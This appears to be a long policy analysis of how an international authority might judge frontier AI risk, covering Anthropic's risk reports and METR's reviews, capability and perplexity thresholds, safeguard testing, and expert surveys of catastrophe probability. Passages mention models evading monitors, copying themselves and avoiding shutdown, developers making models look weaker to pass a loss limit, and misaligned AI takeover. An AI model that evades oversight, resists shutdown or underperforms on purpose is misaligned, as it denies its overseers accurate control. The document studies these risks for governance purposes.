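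The difference in reasons matters more, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose catastrophe requires a model that is capable enough, misaligned and able to get past its safeguards. One assessor gives these conditions probabilities of 10%, 1% and 10%, and another gives them 0.1%, 20% and 50%. Both arrive at one in 10,000, which both might call low. If the developer then trains a model that is certainly capable enough, the first assessor's figure rises to one in 1,000 and the second's to one in ten. An authority that had recorded only the shared verdict or the shared number would have no warning of this disagreement. The disagreement between Anthropic and METR is visible because the reviewers wrote out their reasons.

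METR's review also suggests that Anthropic would have passed a rule based on the most likely answer but failed one that required the developer to rule out a high risk. Drafters would still have to choose between these two standards if the rule contained no number.

METR had already accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions that year without accepting the argument for it. Anthropic's February report rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development as very low. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate. Part of it came from a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The reviewers would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but they accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

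The August report provided a third case. Anthropic treats it as an early warning if AI progress reaches twice its pace before AI began to speed up the work. It told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company gave a central estimate of just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought that the models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold, but the word "low" was imprecise enough that they could again agree that catastrophic risk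 was low.

### Verdicts without the evidence

Outsiders often cannot see the evidence they need to settle such a dispute. METR examined the speed of Anthropic's research in more depth that autumn, with extensive access to private data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. Much of the material had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

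In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so auditors have, in her view, been given a job they cannot do yet. Ajeya Cotra works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own view and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they would not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions.

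Her point is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They reject probabilities because a government could not justify them to the people it restricts. A verdict of "low" or "not low" that depends on redacted evidence is no easier to justify. A company that was refused permission on such grounds could make the same complaint, and so could a citizen who objected to an approval. Judgment is easier to justify than a probability only if the reasoning behind it is public. Companies will resist disclosure for commercial reasons, and governments for security reasons.

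### How readers interpret the words

Even if the reasons were public and the reviewers careful, an international authority would have to send its verdicts to governments that work in different languages. Climate scientists have faced this problem for years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses seven likelihood terms with set meanings. For example, "very likely" means at least 90%, and "unlikely" means no more than 33%.

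David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and his colleagues tested whether the public understands these terms as the panel intends. They asked 25 samples of lay readers, in 24 countries and 17 languages, what probabilities the panel's statements conveyed. They compared statements that used the words alone with statements that added each word's numerical range. Readers who saw only the words gave answers closer to 50% than the panel intended. The ranges brought their answers nearer to the official meanings and helped them tell the terms apart. The gain was largest for the most extreme terms, where adding numbers doubled the rate of correct interpretations, according to Fordham University. Adding the ranges also increased agreement between countries.

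Budescu told a science news website (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that the usual misreading would dilute the panel's message, because people would underestimate some of the dangers. With AI, the same misreading could make people overestimate the danger, because developers mostly use these words to say that something bad is improbable. A reader who pulls "very unlikely" towards 50% will think the system is more dangerous than its developer meant.

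An earlier American experiment by Budescu's group is more worrying for diplomacy, because people's interpretations of the panel's terms varied widely and correlated with their ideology and beliefs. If officials do the same, a government that wants a system approved and one that fears it could each read the same verdict as support for its own view. However, the participants were members of the public, and officials who used a fixed vocabulary every day would probably interpret it more consistently.

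Budescu proposes printing the verbal term together with a numerical range. In advice published by the IPCC (2016), he recommended that authors be allowed to give a narrower range than the standard one where the evidence allows it. If "likely" normally covered 60–85%, they could write "likely (65%–75%)".

Numbers leave room for misunderstanding too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. But everyone knew her estimate and could see that the surprising part was her calling it optimistic. If she had said that the risk was "low", her listeners could not have told whether her estimate or her tolerance for risk was unusual.

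An approval authority could borrow the panel's method but not its scale. The panel's most extreme term for an improbable event, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from zero to 1%. A system with a one in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe each year would get the same label as one with a chance of one in a billion. To distinguish them, the authority would have to define "low", perhaps as below one in 100,000 per year, and that definition would be a risk threshold. If it left the word undefined, its members could sign the same verdict even if their estimates differed a thousandfold, and they might not find out until they voted differently on a more capable system.

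## The case for using probabilities only to set limits that can be tested

An authority could use a probability to write its rules but not to judge individual systems. It would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which abilities would take a system past that level, and then test each applicant's system for those abilities. Koessler and colleagues proposed this in 2024. They think risk thresholds are right in principle, but that risk estimates are too unreliable to use in deciding whether a company may go ahead.

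Koessler and colleagues also think that setting capability thresholds without any risk estimate leads to predictable mistakes. A developer might, without noticing, set its limit for hacking ability at a point that carries far more risk than its limit for biological knowledge. Limits can also be too strict. When the paper was written, companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. A common risk threshold would help correct both mistakes.

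The estimate would still be only one consideration among several. A company could keep a capability threshold that its own estimate indicated was too lax, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. This discretion is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but a company in a hurry could use it to ignore an inconvenient figure. Koessler and colleagues therefore also apply the risk threshold to finished systems. If a system's estimated risk exceeds it, the company must tell its board or the regulator, who might demand more tests or veto the release. This would catch some dangers that the capability thresholds missed.

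### From a tolerance to a safeguard

Campos and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure by deriving pairs of test scores and safeguards from a risk tolerance. They call the test score a *key risk indicator* and the measure of the safeguards a *key control indicator*, which might be the share of attempted misuse that gets past them. Given any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator, the third can be determined. An authority that has chosen a tolerance and knows a model's score can therefore look up the weakest safeguard it may accept.

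Their Cybench example leaves out the arithmetic, but a simple invented case can supply it. Suppose an authority will accept a 1% chance per year that criminals use a certain model to cause $500 million in damage. Analysts expect *N* criminal groups a year to try. A group that gets the model's full help succeeds with probability *q*, which depends on the model's test score, and the safeguards stop a share *b* of the groups from getting that help. The expected number of successful attacks per year is then

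*N* × *q* × (1 − *b*)

If 20 groups try each year and one in a hundred would succeed, the model without safeguards would lead to 0.2 attacks a year, or one every five years. To reduce this to 0.01 attacks a year, the safeguards must stop 95% of the groups. If analysts had judged in advance that a higher score raises the success rate to four in a hundred, and the next model gets that score, the safeguards must stop 98.75%.

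Evaluators can check a requirement like this. If 60 independent attempts to get past the safeguards all fail, then by the rule of three, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the safeguards stop at least 95% of such attempts. The 60 attempts prove little if the testers are less skilled or less persistent than real criminals, so Campos and colleagues ask evaluators to match attackers' effort and want independent parties to vet the tests.

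The procedure works less well for the most severe risks because developers have few safeguards against them. Once a model could do serious harm on its own initiative, Campos and colleagues would require positive evidence that it won't, but as with guaranteed safe AI, practical methods for this are lacking. A developer without the required safeguard must stop, so for these risks the scheme caps what models can do, which puts it much closer to Russell's position than its moderate reputation suggests.

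### How far practitioners agree

The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" because they are more closely related to risk than limits on computing power and easier to measure than risk itself. The Forum is not neutral, since its members already use these thresholds. It also describes a variant, attributed to Meta, that starts with a list of intolerable outcomes and the ways someone might bring them about. Evaluators then test whether a model could uniquely enable one of those outcomes. In a treaty, the word "uniquely" could let a developer escape the limit by showing that a rival's model gives the same help.

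A broader survey found strong support for part of the position and lukewarm support for the rest. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with a set of statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions scored 1.22 on average. A strict rule against deploying any system that exceeds a risk threshold scored exactly zero, and respondents hesitated mainly because current estimates are unreliable. So far, these results match what Koessler and colleagues recommend.

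But using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, the step that distinguishes their position, scored only 0.56. On a closely related statement, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, respondents from the private sector averaged −0.08 and everyone else 0.70. Using capability thresholds to "determine" whether to deploy a system scored 0.79, well below the 1.22 for letting risk thresholds "inform" that decision. "Inform" is easier to agree with than "determine", but the experts had no obvious preference for deciding mainly by capabilities. Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, and the survey's questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, according to its write-up.

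According to the OECD's account, participants in the Paris summit discussion identified a practical reason for the weak support. Several found it hard to translate between a limit on risk and a limit on capability, and uncertainty about how to do so has led to different approaches. The participants did agree that governments and other outsiders can test capabilities independently. Developers have not agreed on where the limits should be, but they have tended to set them for the same subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems acting autonomously.

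### Where the disputed probability returns

In the invented case, the safeguards required depend on the analysts' figure of 20 criminal groups. If one government's analysts expect a single group to try each year, the risk is already at the 1% limit and the model needs no safeguards. If another government's analysts expect 200, the safeguards must stop 99.5% of them, and showing that they do would take about 600 failed attempts. The two governments can agree on the tolerance, the test and the model's score, and still disagree about whether the developer has to add safeguards.

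The disagreement is now at least about something easier to investigate, because police and intelligence services have some knowledge of how many criminal groups attempt large attacks. How much analysts can narrow the gap depends on how they estimate each step between a test result and a harm. No comparable records exist for AI systems that escape control on their own initiative, so the figure would again be mostly opinion.

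Developers would also still have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues concede that a low estimate would loosen the capability threshold, though its effect would be less visible than if it decided a single approval. As one remedy, they suggest dividing the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one might judge how much the model helps someone with the initial idea, another how much it helps them acquire the pathogen, and others the remaining stages up to release. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to manipulate the overall estimate.

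Even a well-chosen limit can go out of date. Regulators initially used training computation as a stand-in for danger. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and an American executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting limit of 10^26. Both rested on the observation that bigger training runs produced more capable models. Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) that companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer when it answers. A model could then gain abilities without any change in the training computation that regulators measured.

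Tests of ability become outdated too, as their tasks become too easy for newer models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. An authority might have to replace its tests every year or so, and each replacement would reopen the question of which score is too dangerous.

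### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit that would not require a new test for each generation of models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so a lower figure means better prediction. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

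OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would promise not to cross a first limit based on perplexity and other measurements until they could monitor their models better. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

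Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

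Like the scheme of Campos and colleagues, the proposal requires a safeguard when a measured ability reaches a set level, but it has no risk tolerance. Companies that disagree about the probability of catastrophe could therefore all sign it. However, they would have no agreed reason for choosing 0.70 over 0.65, because nobody has worked out what risk corresponds to either figure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o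 and o3 have about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, but scores only 137, according to the table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A limit that barred models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. Developers usually want good test scores, but under a limit on loss they would want their models to look worse than they are. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would assign almost no probability to text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be very high even though it would be nearly as useful.

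Companies could get different scores for equally good models without cheating. Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second has crossed a limit of 0.70. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves.

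Some of these problems look fixable. An outside body could test every model on the same secret text and divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. But no fix would make loss measure what a model learns after pretraining, and a cap might make that problem worse. Lorica stresses Kaplan's point that companies would then try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better ways to train.

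Kaplan's criticism is strongest against using loss as the only limit, which Pachocki did not propose. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances made outside pretraining and is hard to compare across companies. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing AI development, and would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. It may also improve on the older approach of limiting computing power alone. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* preferred it because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

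Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A model that wrongly passed one of them might fail another. But METR could not publish most of its best evidence about how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and a test that only the company and its chosen evaluator can see would not reassure a foreign government.

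### What states would gain

If one government put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% and another put it at 25%, neither would sign a treaty that adopted the other's figure, but both might agree to bar developers from releasing any model able to guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen, unless its safeguards withstand 600 skilled attempts to extract the instructions. The more worried government would regard this rule as a bare minimum. The other would still want protection from terrorists, whatever it thought about extinction.

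States could accept the same test for different reasons, even if they tolerate different levels of risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison of industries and jurisdictions in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Governments that differ this much on ordinary industrial accidents are unlikely to agree on one figure for AI.

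Disputes about compliance would also be easier to resolve. Inspectors who disagree about whether a system's safeguards stop 99.5% of attacks can run the attacks again, whereas no experiment can show whether the system's risk is one in a thousand or one in a million. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts agreed more strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) than with any of the other 97 statements. They also agreed that thresholds should be consistent between countries (1.14). Verification would require far more access than companies now give. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. An international inspector would need at least that much access in every country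 with a leading developer.

Governments could also argue about the limit once, in advance, instead of at every approval. This would reduce the commercial pressure on the decision. Some pressure would remain, because developers can often predict how capable their next model will be, so a government with a leading AI company would know roughly which limit would block that company's next model.

The argument would start again when the test went out of date. Suppose a new model passes every test but can cause harm in a way the drafters did not foresee. The worried government would want to tighten the rule, and the other could reply that the developer had done everything the treaty required. If the treaty also stated the harm it was meant to prevent and how much risk of it the parties would accept, the worried government would have grounds to demand a change, but the parties would first have had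 to agree on that figure. They could instead let each limit expire after a year or two unless they renewed it. A government that was content with an old test would then have to win support for keeping it.

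## What expert estimates say and whether they can be trusted

An authority that wanted to set an acceptable level of risk, or choose tests based on that level, would have to start from what experts already believe. The most careful studies of those beliefs come from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered superforecasting. Other surveys have polled far more people but asked less of each person, and in autumn 2026 several prominent AI researchers announced their own estimates.

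### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor later used as evidence that such forecasts are guesses. Its 169 participants were either experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, or superforecasters with a good record on questions that resolve within about two years. They could earn bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for predicting other participants' answers.

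The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster saw a 1% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median expert 6%. For a catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity, the figures were 9% and 20%. For extinction caused by AI, they were about 0.38% and 3%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

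Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Some later blamed the format, in which mostly anonymous teammates exchanged written comments and might take a week to reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Their AI estimates may therefore partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is. Participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates for every danger, but that skill may not carry over to predicting events.

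### A longer argument between the two sides

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were experts worried about AI. The Institute found these experts through the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and talking by video, and the median worried participant spent 31.

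A group sceptical of AI risk and a group worried about it estimated the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the collapse of civilisation, by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their change of view to the arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute then investigated why the two sides disagreed. Misunderstanding did not explain much, since each side could summarise the other's case well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the worried group's list, that survival requires many things to go right.

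Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. Participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Even one of the best was likely to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would move them. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment research, so evidence that persuaded one group would often not persuade the other.

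Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

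Most of the gap disappeared when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, including a huge fall in population or well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

The two groups' disagreement rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group began with the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the study thought that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on such arguments. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade skilled forecasters counts heavily against it.

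### How the short-range forecasts turned out

If one side had predicted recent events much better, an authority could give that side's long-range estimates more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the sides' accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups expected far more progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their underestimates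 of AI.

The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

That result supports the sceptics, who expect slow change, but the AI results support their opponents. The two sides disagree about whether a catastrophe by 2100 is more like the slow-moving quantities or more like the AI benchmarks, and the record cannot settle that. The Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk, but the test was small and few of its questions concerned anything like a catastrophe, so it could have missed a weak link.

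Forecasters with good records do not always give low estimates, either. In 2022, Samotsvety, a team that did unusually well in a public forecasting contest, estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses that figure as one of its inputs.

### The expert panels of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts and also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its most recent results on catastrophe, from a survey in May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability of a catastrophe related to AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave separate answers for two scenarios. In 2030, AI is merely a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or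 surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

Assuming slow progress, the median expert gave a probability of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. An authority that wanted one number would first have to judge how likely each scenario is, which is another disputed forecast.

The fivefold difference by 2100 gives a rough idea of how much the superforecasters' earlier mistake about the speed of AI progress matters. If fully correcting it had also raised their estimate of extinction fivefold, from 0.38% to about 2%, they would still have been below the experts' 3%. The mistake therefore accounts for some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

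Experts and superforecasters nearly agree about the chance of smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Members of the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters seem to disagree about whether such a disaster could grow into one that kills hundreds of millions. Some forecasters wrote that they expected early disasters to prompt protective rules before that could happen.

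A second study produced much higher figures for a much broader event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 international experts in late 2025 using a three-round Delphi process, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. They rated 24 kinds of risk over the five years to late 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy.

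The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies took no further measures. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, that estimate fell to 12% and the one for misalignment fell from about 17% to 9%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

The definition explains much of this. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Five years of losses at that rate would exceed $100 billion even if no one died, although AI would be responsible for only part of the total. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have focused on one type of harm because it was easy to quantify, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold. They call the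 figures summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. Because the risks overlap, readers also cannot add the figures to find the chance of at least one catastrophe, which the experts did not estimate.

### Surveys of researchers and officials

The figure journalists and campaigners quote most often comes from a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This question had no time limit, though some respondents received a version that covered the next 100 years.

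*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered the main version. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. An authority reporting "the view of AI researchers" could therefore triple its figure by choosing the mean over the median.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the danger of extinction for granted. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates the field's concern. When a different survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries to say in their own words what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, according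 to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This does not contradict the median of 5%, since a person can think extinction has a one in twenty chance and worry more about something more likely.

Other surveys measure attitudes to policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Someone could hold that opinion at almost any estimate of the risk, depending on what they think would be lost by delaying.

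Government negotiators may care more about what their own security officials believe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and policymakers, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI. Forty per cent thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% put the risk at or above their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The survey closed before a series of incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models, and its lead author expects these would have changed the answers.

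None of these results shows a Chinese negotiator what Chinese experts think. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying experts in both countries on what the risks are and how to address them. Its authors expect contradictory answers and no clear majority, but hope the survey would reveal unnoticed agreement across borders. The survey would be cheap, and both governments would have more reason to accept it if institutions from each country wrote the questions together.

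### The public estimates of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives and drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The article also cites older estimates, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase could cover far more than extinction, so his higher number does not show that he is more worried than Hubinger.

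In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a chance of about 50% that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, though he writes that he is not claiming precision. He means that several basic debates about AI safety remain open and that nobody should expect to settle them before it is too late to change course. He concludes that governments should pause AI development now, without waiting for agreement.

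Irving's 50% reflects how little he thinks anyone knows, and someone who knew equally little might have said 20%. Axios notes that people inside an AI company may use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as a safety warning.

Some estimates also assume that governments do nothing. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An authority could not use this figure to estimate the risk under its own rules, because the figure assumes there are no such rules. The *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also distinguishes people who think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. Listeners who mistake the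 second belief for the first may give up on stopping a catastrophe they could have prevented.

One person can also give very different figures. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as saying that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, but that he actually thinks the existential threat is above 50%. The second statement has no time limit, so the two may be compatible, but a government that heard only one would get a very different idea of his view than if it had heard only the other.

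### Estimates that repeat one another

Once someone publishes an estimate, other people build on it. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a worked example with a 75% chance of losing control of AI during a full-speed takeoff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* used that 75% as the baseline for an economic model in which coordination between developers lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. With Samotsvety's 25% as the baseline, the reduction is 21 points. The paper reports both results, but a negotiator who heard only about the 69-point reduction might not realise how much of it came from the baseline.

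Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave. Newer models agreed even more closely. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the expert polls, and warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist. An official who asked three AI systems for a second opinion would probably get an answer near 10% from each and could mistake the answers for three independent confirmations.

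When experts repeat one another's estimates, it is hard to know how many separate judgments lie behind them. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative things for both sides to learn would be whether their own peers had changed their minds. If experts follow one another in this way, a survey of a thousand may contain much less information than its size suggests.

### How much of the spread is real

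The table compares the main estimates. The last column converts each one to an average yearly risk, as if the risk were spread evenly over the period. Few of the forecasters believe that it is, so the column only adjusts for the different periods the estimates cover, such as a decade or a century.

| Who | Event | Period | Estimate | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or collapse | To 2100 | 0.12% | 0.002% |
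| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of humanity dies | To 2100 | 2% | 0.03% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No limit | 5% | n/a |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of humanity dies | To 2100 | 10% | 0.14% |
| Worried experts, 2023 | Extinction or collapse | To 2100 | 20% | 0.3% |
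| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% | Over 1% |
| Delphi experts, 2025, dangerous capabilities | A million deaths, $100 billion or similar | Five years | 21.5% | 4.7% |
| Irving, 2026 | Everyone dies | Not stated | About 50% | n/a |

Expert estimates depend heavily on how the event is defined. The 2026 panel gave a 62% probability to an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, but 1% to 5% to the death of a tenth of humanity by the same date. The first estimate is 12 to 62 times the second. The deadline matters nearly as much, since the panel's estimate for rapid progress is ten times as high by 2100 as by 2030.

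The format of the question can matter even more, at least for people who are not used to it. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in X") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. The two versions may have offered different examples of familiar risks, and readers disagree about whether the format or the examples caused the drop. An Institute employee thinks tournament participants were less susceptible, because the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a much weaker effect would matter to an authority trying to distinguish a risk of one in ten thousand from one in a million.

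About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People may go to such meetups because they already worry about AI, or start worrying because of what they hear there. Either way, the experts were not a representative sample of people who know about AI. The 2023 project recruited people for their opposing views, so its 250-fold gap shows how far apart informed people can be rather than the typical gap between them. By comparison, the medians of the two tournament groups differed by a factor of about eight.

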